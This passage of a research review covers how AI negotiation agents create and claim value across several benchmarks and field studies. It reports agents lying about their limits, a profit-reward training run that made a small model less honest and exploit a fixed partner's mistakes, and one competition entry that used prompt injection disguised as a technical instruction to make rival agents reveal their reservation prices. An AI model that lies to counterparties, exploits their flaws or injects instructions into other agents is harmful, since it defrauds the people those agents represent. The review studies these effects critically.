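Zhu and colleagues measured value creation by having each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself 20 times and dividing the joint surplus by the maximum possible in the case. The student pairs averaged 0.874. GPT-5 averaged 0.960, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 also beat the students by a statistically significant margin. Six models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.800.

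The researchers then repeated the test with a scaffold, which is a set of instructions that the model works through privately before each message. In the first part, the model records all offers and infers what the other side cares about and how strongly, noting its evidence. In the second, it uses this record to plan its next message. The planning instructions cover both skills. They tell the model to give up what matters little to it and much to the other side, but also to open with an ambitious offer and resist any proposal worse than the other side's best so far.

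| Model | Surplus without scaffold | Verified deals out of 20 | Surplus with scaffold | Verified deals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 19 | 0.970 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 20 | 0.948 | 18 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 19 | 0.962 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 19 | 0.903 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 20 | 0.860 | 12 |

With the scaffold, no model was significantly worse than the students and five were better. Six models improved significantly on their earlier results, while those that had already beaten the students hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues also tested the record-keeping part alone on 12 of the models. Three improved significantly, and adding the planning part raised that to six. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning trades, not just from tracking what the other side wants.

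But these averages cover only negotiations that ended in a verified agreement, and some models reached fewer of them with the scaffold. If every other negotiation counts as zero, the scaffold lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 0.75 to 0.52 and Grok-3's from 0.81 to 0.72, while Claude Opus 4.5's still rises from 0.76 to 0.90. Counting them as zero may be too harsh, since in some of them the two copies may have made a deal but recorded different terms. Even so, the scaffold's effect on total value is less clear than its effect on the quality of completed deals.

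### Do models that create more also claim more?

To rank the models as competitors, Zhu and colleagues paired each with every other model in three further cases: another job offer, a licensing contract, and a contractor's quote in which only the price is open. They then estimated a skill level θ for each model. Leaving aside adjustments for who speaks first and who plays which role, model i's expected share of the surplus against model j is

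1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Two equally skilled models each have an expected share of 50%. Across all three cases, GPT-5's estimated skill was 0.22 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, which corresponds to an expected share of about 56% for GPT-5. The gap was 0.58 against ERNIE 4.5, the lowest-ranked model, which corresponds to an expected share of about 64%.

The next table compares these shares with the surplus that each model created with its own copy, all without the scaffold.

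| Model | Joint surplus in mirror play | Share when several issues are open | Share when only price is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 55.7% | 63.1% |
| Grok-4 | 0.943 | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.902 | 44.8% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 58.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 47.1% | 52.1% |

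GPT-5 did well at everything, but Claude Opus 4.5 claimed the largest share of any model in the contracts with several issues while ranking eleventh of 13 at creating surplus. Grok-3 Mini ranked fifth at creating surplus and eleventh at claiming it. Based on the averages Zhu and colleagues published, the rank correlation between creating and claiming surplus is about 0.4 across all 13 models, which could be due to chance with so few models. The correlation rises to about 0.8 with the scaffold. This may be because the scaffold makes up for poor planning, which had held some models back at either creating or claiming surplus, and leaves differences in general ability, which helps with both.

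The two skills therefore overlap but are not the same, and ranking models by their shares would have been a poor guide to which ones find good deals. But the comparison is limited because the mirror-play case and the competitive cases are different negotiations, and a model might be good at one job offer and bad at another. A share also doesn't show how large the surplus was, so the deals in which Claude Opus 4.5 took 59% of the surplus may have been bigger or smaller than its rivals' deals.

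How much value an agent claims also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first when several issues were open and eleventh when only the price was. Against students, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus when buying property but 46.2% when negotiating a job offer, and the gap between 46.2% and half could be due to chance. The students had been coached on multi-issue bargaining immediately before the job offer negotiation, so Zhu and colleagues can't say how much of the change came from the coaching and how much from the different task.

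### Lies and reputation

In PieArena, a language model judged the messages without knowing which model had written them. It counted about 40 lies per 100 messages from Gemini 3 Pro, 34 from GPT-5.2 and 32 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok-4 told only 11 and still took slightly more than half of the surplus, so a model did not need to lie often to compete. Some models lied far more when price was the only term to negotiate. The rate rose from 6 to 47 per 100 messages for o4-mini-high, and from 23 to 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price encourages stories about costs, urgency and rival quotes that nobody can check. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied less in price-only negotiations, with 24 lies per 100 messages compared with 48 when the contracts had more terms.

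Among 3,270 multi-issue deals, telling one more lie per message than the counterparty was associated with a share about 3.2 percentage points larger, after adjusting for which models were negotiating. At that rate, the difference in lying between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 would correspond to less than 1 point. This is a correlation, and a negotiator may lie more because the talks are already going its way. Zhu and colleagues also excluded every deal that left either side no better off than walking away, because their calculation needed shares between 0 and 1. The excluded deals include those in which a lie would have done the most harm.

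The judge's reputation scores did not track honesty. GPT-5.2 had the second-highest lie rate and the best reputation of all 13 models. Within negotiations, the side with the better reputation tended to take a smaller share. A reputation one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.8 fewer points, close in size to the 1.9-point difference associated with one standard deviation more lying. In this data, reputation seems to reflect how accommodating a model was at least as much as whether it told the truth.

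### Warmth, dominance and the MIT competition

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, included counterparty ratings in agents' scores. In their online competition in February 2025, 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents played 180,098 negotiations, including a preliminary round. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers scored the agents on value claimed, value created, the impression they left on counterparties, and the number of turns they took.

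The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and, separately, for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests), so an agent can be high on both. Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents reached more deals, created and claimed more value, and earned better ratings. Dominant agents also claimed more value, but they caused more impasses.

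Among completed deals only, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and no longer created more value, while dominant agents earned more. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents succeeded by avoiding impasses rather than by getting better terms in the deals they made. Avoiding impasses still creates value, but it is a different ability from spotting a trade such as early delivery. A benchmark that reports only average joint surplus does not distinguish between the two abilities.

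Comparing only completed deals can also mislead. If a warm agent closes difficult negotiations that a cold agent would lose, those deals may have thin margins and lower the warm agent's average. Participants also chose how warm to make their agents, so those who wrote friendly instructions may have written better instructions in other ways.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announces the study's publication in a scientific journal, describes two entries that show which behavior scores well. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, without regard for fairness. So many counterparties walked away that it struggled even to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned by listening to extract as much value as possible. It did well on every measure, including its counterparties' ratings.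 Its rapport may have helped both sides find better terms, or it may have led counterparties to disclose things that cost them money. Counterparties would likely rate it highly in either case, so their ratings don't show which happened.

The ruthless agent failed because its counterparties could leave. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will stay however badly it is treated. The competition's results may therefore be weak evidence about agents that bargain with people who have nowhere else to go.

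"Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, used prompt injection. It sent other agents a message disguised as a technical instruction, which led them to reveal what they were prepared to offer, and then it questioned any proposal worse than that. This closely fits the definition of exploitation, because a competent counterparty would not have answered, and the agent used the answers to press for better terms. A benchmark that measures skill by value claimed counts this trick as negotiating skill.

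The agent's ratings were among the lowest 12% in the competition, which pulled down its overall position. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as evidence that exploitation has a downside for the agent that uses it. But its counterparties may have rated it poorly because it relentlessly questioned their offers, not because it stole their information. If so, a more polite version of the same attack could keep the profit without the low ratings. The ratings are also limited because other AI agents produced them. In a validation study, they correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, which means they account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings.

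The overall winner, "NegoMate", shows that an agent can claim and create value at the same time. Before every negotiation, its instructions made it work out its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the counterparty's likely priorities, and keep that reasoning hidden. It earned the most points in the multi-issue cases, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, and had the second-highest ratings. Hiding priorities is ordinary in bargaining, and it did not stop the agent from finding good trades.

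### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Salesforce, 2026) tested whether language models that know a counterparty's priorities use them to find better trades or to demand more. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, model, warranty and colour. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The researchers scored each side from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract.

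| Who receives the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. Judged by its own payoff, the seller would seem a worse negotiator with the information, but judged by the sum of the scores, it would seem slightly better. More talks also failed, so the small rise in the sum may disappear once failed talks are counted.

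The model's private reasoning showed that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Sellers then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer conceded instead. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price did.

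The researchers tried to fix this by requiring each agent to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. The quality of completed deals hardly changed. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, which lowered the average sum of the two scores from about 1.01 to 0.93 when failed talks counted as zero. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* concludes that stating a sensible trade is not enough, because the agents did not coordinate their trades over several turns. The scaffold in PieArena, by contrast, improved the deals of several models, perhaps because it carried a record and a plan from one turn to the next. But the two studies also used different models and cases, so comparing them doesn't show whether that was the reason.

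Accurate knowledge of a counterparty creates or takes value only when an agent acts on it. Information helped the pairs slightly in finding efficient contracts, but it didn't make the informed side better at taking value. The models would have scored highly on a test of how well they describe their counterparty's preferences, but that test alone would have predicted neither result. The researchers repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1, but both models are older, and stronger negotiators may use the same knowledge to make better trades, take larger shares, or both.

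### Similar totals from different behaviour

A benchmark can measure joint surplus well without showing how agents reached it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Every player valued a green chip at $0.50, but each had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. The researchers ran the same games with 216 people, with two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and with Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were conventional programs that kept a list of the other players' possible values, removed those that conflicted with the trades those players accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for themselves.

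The Bayesian agents created the most surplus, reaching 74% of the theoretical maximum in the simplest version of the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro created less than people did. GPT-4o created about as much as people, but it proposed different kinds of trades. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, and many said afterwards that fairness and cooperation had guided them. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed some trades that would have lost them money. Both models date from 2024, so these results describe an early stage of the technology.

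The Bayesian agents were the greediest, and they created the most value. They usually asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused, but a greedy offer can move more goods to the player who values them most. Suppose a red chip is worth $0.80 to one player and $0.20 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the first player swaps one green chip for one red chip, each player gains $0.30. If the first player demands two red chips instead, it gains $1.10 and the other gains only $0.10, but the total doubles from $0.60 to $1.20. The second player still has reason to accept because it gains too. Aggressive terms are therefore not evidence that an agent creates less value or exploits anyone.

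Qian and colleagues could not test for exploitation, because each group contained only one kind of player. Bayesian agents, which refuse any trade that loses them money, bargained only with each other. People who like equal swaps, or language models that give chips away, might have fared much worse against the Bayesian agents. A high joint surplus among players of the same kind therefore does not show how an agent would treat a weaker counterparty.

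### What would separate the two skills

To test whether an agent can find better terms as well as rescue deals, a benchmark needs several issues that the two sides weigh differently. It also needs some cases in which no deal is worthwhile.

A benchmark also needs partners of varied competence. The 13 models in PieArena differ widely in ability, but its ranking formula gives each one a single skill level and uses only the difference between two levels. If an agent were especially good at profiting from weak partners, the formula would rate it as somewhat stronger in general. Zhu and colleagues have published their data, so others can look at how each model's results vary with its partner. But weak and strong models differ in many ways, so a cleaner test would use the same partner twice, once with a specific weakness and once without it. For "Inject+Voss", the organisers could give its counterparties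 a defence against disguised instructions and see how much of its profit remains.

A benchmark has to record both sides' payoffs for every negotiation, including those that fail, and if possible in a common unit such as money. The Salesforce study scores each side on a range from its worst outcome to its best, so adding the two scores assumes that the whole range is worth the same to both sides.

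Suppose two agents each sell the machine to a buyer who knows its value and to one who mistakenly expects it to be worth 130. The first agent proposes early delivery at 95 to both buyers, and the agent and the buyer each gain 30 from each sale. The second agent sells standard delivery to the informed buyer at 85 and to the mistaken one at 95. It earns 25 and 35, while the buyers gain 15 and 5. Both agents average 30, but the second earns 10 more from the mistaken buyer than from the informed one, and the mistaken buyer gains 10 less.

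## What a more capable agent gains, and from whom

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what people gain when a more capable agent trades for them. For one week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them.

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee's answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel without checking back with the employees.

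The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the assignment was random, people with more desirable goods were no more likely to get Opus. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that people handed over the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

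| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

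### More deals

Two extra deals per person is a large advantage, since the average participant took part in fewer than six per market. The extra deals could reflect value creation, because a deal that both sides accept normally leaves both better off. They could also have replaced other agents' deals, since the agents were competing for the same buyers and goods. If an Opus agent sells a lamp to somebody who would otherwise have bought one from a Haiku agent, its user gains a deal without increasing the total number of deals in the market.

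The published totals allow a rough check of whether Opus created deals that would not otherwise have happened. About half the people in a mixed market had Haiku. If switching to Opus gave each of them two such deals, an all-Opus market would close about 35 more deals than a mixed one, since every deal involves two people. The real market, which was all-Opus, closed 186 deals, while the other three, one all-Opus and two mixed, averaged about 199. There is no sign of extra deals in these totals, though four markets are too few to rule them out. At least part of Opus's advantage in deals probably came at the expense of Haiku users.

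A completed deal may also create less value than it appears to. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Still, 46% of the participants Anthropic surveyed said they would pay for such a service, so the market as a whole seems to have been worth something to them, although they were volunteers spending the company's money.

### Better prices

The price estimates come from 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Differences of $2.68 and $2.45 are substantial when the median item cost $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same person for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was, so the extra $27 came entirely from the buyer.

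Both agents in the $65 sale ran on Opus, however, so the sale doesn't show a strong agent outwitting a weak one. The buyer's agent had advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they split the difference.

Some higher prices may come from finding buyers who value the item more. A Haiku agent offered a lab-grown ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. An Opus agent asked $60 for the same stone, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. If the winning bidder wanted the ruby more than the person who paid $35 did, the joint surplus rose along with the price. Comparing prices for the same item controls for its value to the seller but not for its value to the buyer. Opus's $2.68 advantage as a seller may therefore combine money taken from buyers with value created by finding buyers who wanted the items more.

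The largest price gap in the study is the least informative, because much of it may reflect which goods changed hands rather than how well the agents haggled. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. When the two kinds of buyer bought the same item, the difference was $2.45, less than half as much.

### How much of the price gap was exploitation

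If Opus counts as a competent buyer, a Haiku buyer pays an average of $2.45 more per purchase than a competent buyer would, and the seller receives that money. Whether that is exploitation depends on why the Haiku agent paid more. The seller profited from a weakness if the agent believed a false story about a rival bidder or misjudged what a used bike is worth, but not if it understood the price and preferred a quick, friendly deal. Some of the employees wanted that kind of deal. One asked for an agent that would be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", because the buyers and sellers were colleagues.

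The measure D, which compares an agent's advantage against weak and competent counterparties, would help here. Calculating D for Opus as a seller requires the prices that Opus and Haiku each get for comparable goods from a Haiku buyer and from an Opus buyer. Anthropic's statistical model instead estimates one effect for an Opus seller and another for an Opus buyer, and adds them together. It therefore assumes that Opus earns the same extra $2.68 whoever is buying, which means that D is zero.

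The agents also chose their own trading partners. Anthropic points out that if Opus agents were better at spotting promising opportunities, the price estimates overstate what they gained by bargaining. To separate exploitation from other sources of gain, someone would have to read the negotiations alongside each side's private limits and ask what the weaker agent believed when it agreed.

### Losses that people did not notice

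After the trading, participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, even though the people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, overcharged buyers and underpaid sellers would have given ratings on opposite sides of 4, which would cancel out in the average. The participants' rankings avoid this problem. Before learning which of the four markets was real, participants ranked their results from all four from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split that uneven could easily be chance, but with only 28 people, a real preference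 for Opus could also go undetected.

A loss of this kind is hard to notice in a single deal. The price looks normal to a buyer who pays $14 for something a better agent would have bought for $12. Even when participants saw all four results side by side, they were judging the goods they got as well as the prices they paid. The researchers could measure the disadvantage only because they had sold the same items repeatedly and assigned the models at random, which nobody does in an ordinary market. A company that relied on complaints to find out whether its agent was taking money from weaker counterparties would probably receive very few.

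### Agents that misjudge their own principals

A weak agent can also fail its principal by misunderstanding what the principal wants, even when the counterparty doesn't exploit it. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how often this happens. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, which let the researchers score how well the agent represented them.

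An agent ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the person it represented. Ten books form 45 pairs, so an agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also concludes that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

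This ignorance could leave at least one person worse off in many exchanges. Suppose two agents agree to exchange books, each believing that its person will prefer the new one, and each is right 61% of the time, independently of the other. Both people gain in about 37% of exchanges, both lose in 15%, and one gains while the other loses in the remaining 48%. Real exchanges should go better, since an agent is more likely to be right about books its person loves or hates.

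When one person gains and the other loses, the exchange technically meets the definition of exploitation, because the gain depends on what the other agent didn't know. But neither agent could have noticed the mistake, so a more scrupulous counterparty would not prevent it, though a longer interview would.

The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. The second-hand market gave a similar result. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference fell to about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either. Instructions did matter in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues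 ran, but its entrants designed and refined whole strategies, while most of the employees had only stated a preference about bargaining style.

In the book market, agents told to be tough and merciless got slightly better results, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Financial Times story. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately made concessions, such as accepting a book lower on their list, so that every agent could get one.

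Such a concession can create value while making the agent look worse. Suppose an agent takes a book worth 6 to its person instead of one worth 9, and the better book goes to someone who values it at 8 and would otherwise have got nothing. The first person loses 3, the second gains 8, and the total rises by 5. A score based only on the agent's own result shows only the loss of 3. In this market the concession also served the organisers' stated goal that everyone take home a book they would like. A principal who wanted the best available book might object, and the company has asked law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair outcome.

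If the model matters more than the instructions, people with a cheap agent can't make up the difference by telling it to bargain harder. 凤凰网 quotes Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, as saying that capable models could give expert bargaining to people who lack the time to learn it or the money to hire a negotiator. She also says the gap in bargaining power could widen if the best-resourced people are the main users of the strongest agents.

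### When capability enlarges the surplus

In a second-hand market, nobody knows exactly what each object is worth to each person. Liang and Xu avoided this problem in their supply-chain negotiations by giving both sides exact payoffs. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Over at most ten rounds, the two negotiate a quantity q and a total payment T. If S(q) is the number of units the buyer expects to sell out of an order of q, their gains are

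buyer: 60·S(q) − T

seller: T − 30q

and the joint surplus is 60·S(q) − 30q. The payment cancels out, so the quantity alone determines how much value the deal creates.

An extra unit costs 30 to make and brings in 60 if it sells, so it is worth producing if it has at least an even chance of selling. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the best order is therefore about 80 units, which yields a surplus of about 2,160. An order of 60 yields about 1,795, or 83% of the maximum, however the two sides divide it.

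Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate with copies of themselves. They grouped the models into three tiers and compared their results with what theory predicts for perfectly rational bargainers.

| Tier | Talks that end in a deal | Average rounds | Share of maximum surplus | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
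| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Rational bargainers | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Here, greater capability created value. The flagship models realised about 8 percentage points more of the possible surplus than the baseline models. The baseline models lost roughly 3 of those points by failing to reach a deal and the other 5 by agreeing on the wrong quantity. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three baseline models, realised 98.7% of the possible surplus, about the same as the flagships. Most of the gap came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that do not reason at length before they answer, which realised only 84.6% and 89.8%.

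The flagships' lead disappears when gains shrink with delay. The instructions told each agent how much a gain would shrink with every round of waiting, from 10% for the most patient to 60% for the least. Flagship models usually made and rejected more proposals before settling, so they found better quantities but lost the benefit through delay. A round between two language models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test, not as an estimate of real losses from delay. But a firm whose managers have to approve each offer might find that the slower search isn't worthwhile.

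### Who keeps the surplus when the agents are unequal

*The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of consumer markets by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and colleagues, paired agents of different strengths. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers in evenly matched negotiations, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). The sellers' figure is larger partly because it is a share of the profit, while the buyers' figure is a share of the price. If a shop buys an item for 80 and sells it for 100, a 2% change in the price is 10% of its profit.

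Pei describes the stronger agents as exploiting the weaker ones, but harder bargaining could have produced the same price difference. One buyer's agent was plainly weak. It had a budget of $500 and agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. If $500 was the buyer's true limit, the agent should have made no deal. The seller's agent may have simply accepted a price that the buyer's agent had no authority to pay.

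Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, with each model as buyer and as seller, which is closer to the comparison missing from the second-hand market. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus. The figure for GPT-5.2 buying from GPT-5-mini is inferred from their finding that swapping the two models' roles moves the split by roughly 17 points.

| Buyer | Share when GPT-5.2 sells | Share when GPT-5-mini sells |
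|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | about 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Using the stronger model as the buyer adds 2.7 points against a strong seller and about 10 against a weak one, so D is about 7 points. The weak seller keeps about 48% of the surplus where GPT-5.2 would have kept 62%. The stronger buyer's extra gain therefore came largely from the seller's weakness, and left the seller worse off. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but we can't tell from it whether GPT-5-mini misjudged its position or just gave in sooner.

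A low share doesn't always mean a lack of ability. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, realised 98.7% of the possible surplus in mirror play, but as a seller to the other companies' flagships it kept only 27%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% in the same role. Qwen3-Max could evidently work out a good contract, so its low share may reflect a habit of conceding when it sells. These concessions lose money for its principal, but whether the buyer is exploiting a weakness depends on whether the model could have recognised that it was giving too much away.

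As models improve, the balance in tasks like this one is likely to shift from creating value towards claiming it. A model that realises 98.9% of the possible surplus can add at most 1.1 points by finding better quantities. A stronger model could raise its profit much further only by reaching agreement sooner or by taking more from its counterparties. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 took about 14 points more of the surplus against GPT-5-mini than against another copy of itself.

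## What agents learn when they are rewarded for their own profit

Training that rewards a model for its own profit can also make it better at taking value from its counterparty. *Used Car Salesbots?*, a University of Edinburgh study, measured how such training changes an agent's prices and honesty. The researchers first tested how five off-the-shelf models bargain without this training.

### Knowing the other side's limit

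A buyer and a seller haggle over a cheap grocery item for up to six rounds. In each round, both submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, so a bid of $2.20 and an ask of $2.00 for a bag of rice lead to a sale at $2.10. The seller's walk-away price always comes from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so a trade always creates a surplus, which is lost if they fail to agree.

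The researchers varied whether both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither knew the other's limit. An agent that didn't know the other's limit had only the range of possible values. GPT-5.2 then read the messages, the offers and both true limits, and scored the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity.

| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit | Ignores or questions everything |
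| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages, but with distrust |
| 2 | Keeps quiet about what would hurt it | Questions claims it cannot verify |
| 3 | Is fairly open, but pursues its own interest | Tends to trust without pushing back |
| 4 | Helps the other side at its own expense | Trusts even at its own expense |

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the copy that knew both sides' limits did worse than the uninformed one every time. Bargaining theory, by contrast, predicts that the informed side can take most of the surplus.

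| Model | Informed seller's share | Its honesty | Informed buyer's share | Its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 1.09 | 31.8% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 1.04 | 35.1% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 1.20 | 36.9% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 1.13 | 33.4% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 1.25 | 34.5% | 1.23 |

The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an extreme price and the informed side conceding towards it. The informed agents usually misled their counterparties, who were mildly credulous (scores between 2.25 and 2.69), but still did worse than them.

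In individual negotiations, agents that lied sometimes gained a lot. In one where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it could not sell a loaf of bread for less than $2.30, though its true limit was $1.32. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus.

### Training against a partner that cannot learn

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus, or zero if it made no deal. They trained only the buyer in some runs and only the seller in others. The partner was a copy of the original model that stayed unchanged during training. Only the trained side knew the other side's limit.

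Training used two update rules, GRPO and a variant called CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update. The table compares the trained agents with the original model on the same cases. Prices and gains are fractions of the surplus.

| Trained agent | Price shift in its favour | Change in its average gain | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
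| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller exploited buyers the most. On a scale where 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's, its average price was 1.025, so buyers on average paid more than the item was worth to them. The buyer's average gain fell from 0.631 to −0.029. The seller's own gain rose by only 0.18 because its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points.

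A trade requires a bid at least as high as the ask, and the price is the midpoint of the two. The price can therefore exceed the buyer's limit only if the buyer makes the mistake of bidding above it. A competent buyer would not do this, whatever the seller told it, so the part of the price above the limit is clearly exploitation. The rest of the increase is harder to classify, because a well-informed seller could in theory take most of the surplus even from a perfectly rational buyer.

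In a third set of runs, the model trained by self-play, with one set of weights acting as both buyer and seller. Prices mostly moved towards the seller, and the two copies closed fewer deals. A result nearer an even split might have been expected, since a model that learns to overcharge in one role could also learn to refuse in the other. The joint surplus fell by up to 0.14 of the maximum, with the largest loss when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit. When the trained model played both sides, again without knowing the other's limit, the loss was 0.08.

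In one sale of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before training, the model closed the deal at about $5.84. After self-play, the seller asked for $7.00 while saying it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties", and the two settled at $6.50, which was $0.33 above the buyer's limit. The seller's honesty score fell from 2 to 0, although its message before training had been almost the same. The judge could see the offers as well as the messages, so the lower score may partly reflect the worse price that came with similar wording.

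Other details also make the size of the honesty drop uncertain. The researchers converted rewards to ranks within each group of practice negotiations. Without that step, the CISPO buyer's drop halved to about 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's was still 0.30. The untrained seller's score also fell by about 0.1 in two conditions when it faced the CISPO buyer. The GRPO result is cleaner and supports the conclusion that rewarding an agent for its own profit can make it less honest, even without an explicit reward for deception.

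It is unclear how far this extends to stronger agents. Qwen3-8B is small, and the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save compute. It was also the practice partner, and a more capable partner might never bid above its limit. The agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a seller that overcharged a buyer never had to face that buyer again.

### Why the reward favours a partner's flaws

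A frozen partner makes the same kinds of mistake throughout training, so those mistakes are as dependable as the rules of the game. Suppose the practice buyer for the machine in the earlier examples always accepts a price of 80, but also accepts 105 half the time because it sometimes fails to apply its limit of 100.

| Seller's price | How often the buyer accepts | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
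|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Always | 20 | 20 |
| 105 | Half the time | 22.5 | −2.5 |
| 105, if the buyer respects its limit | Never | 0 | 0 |

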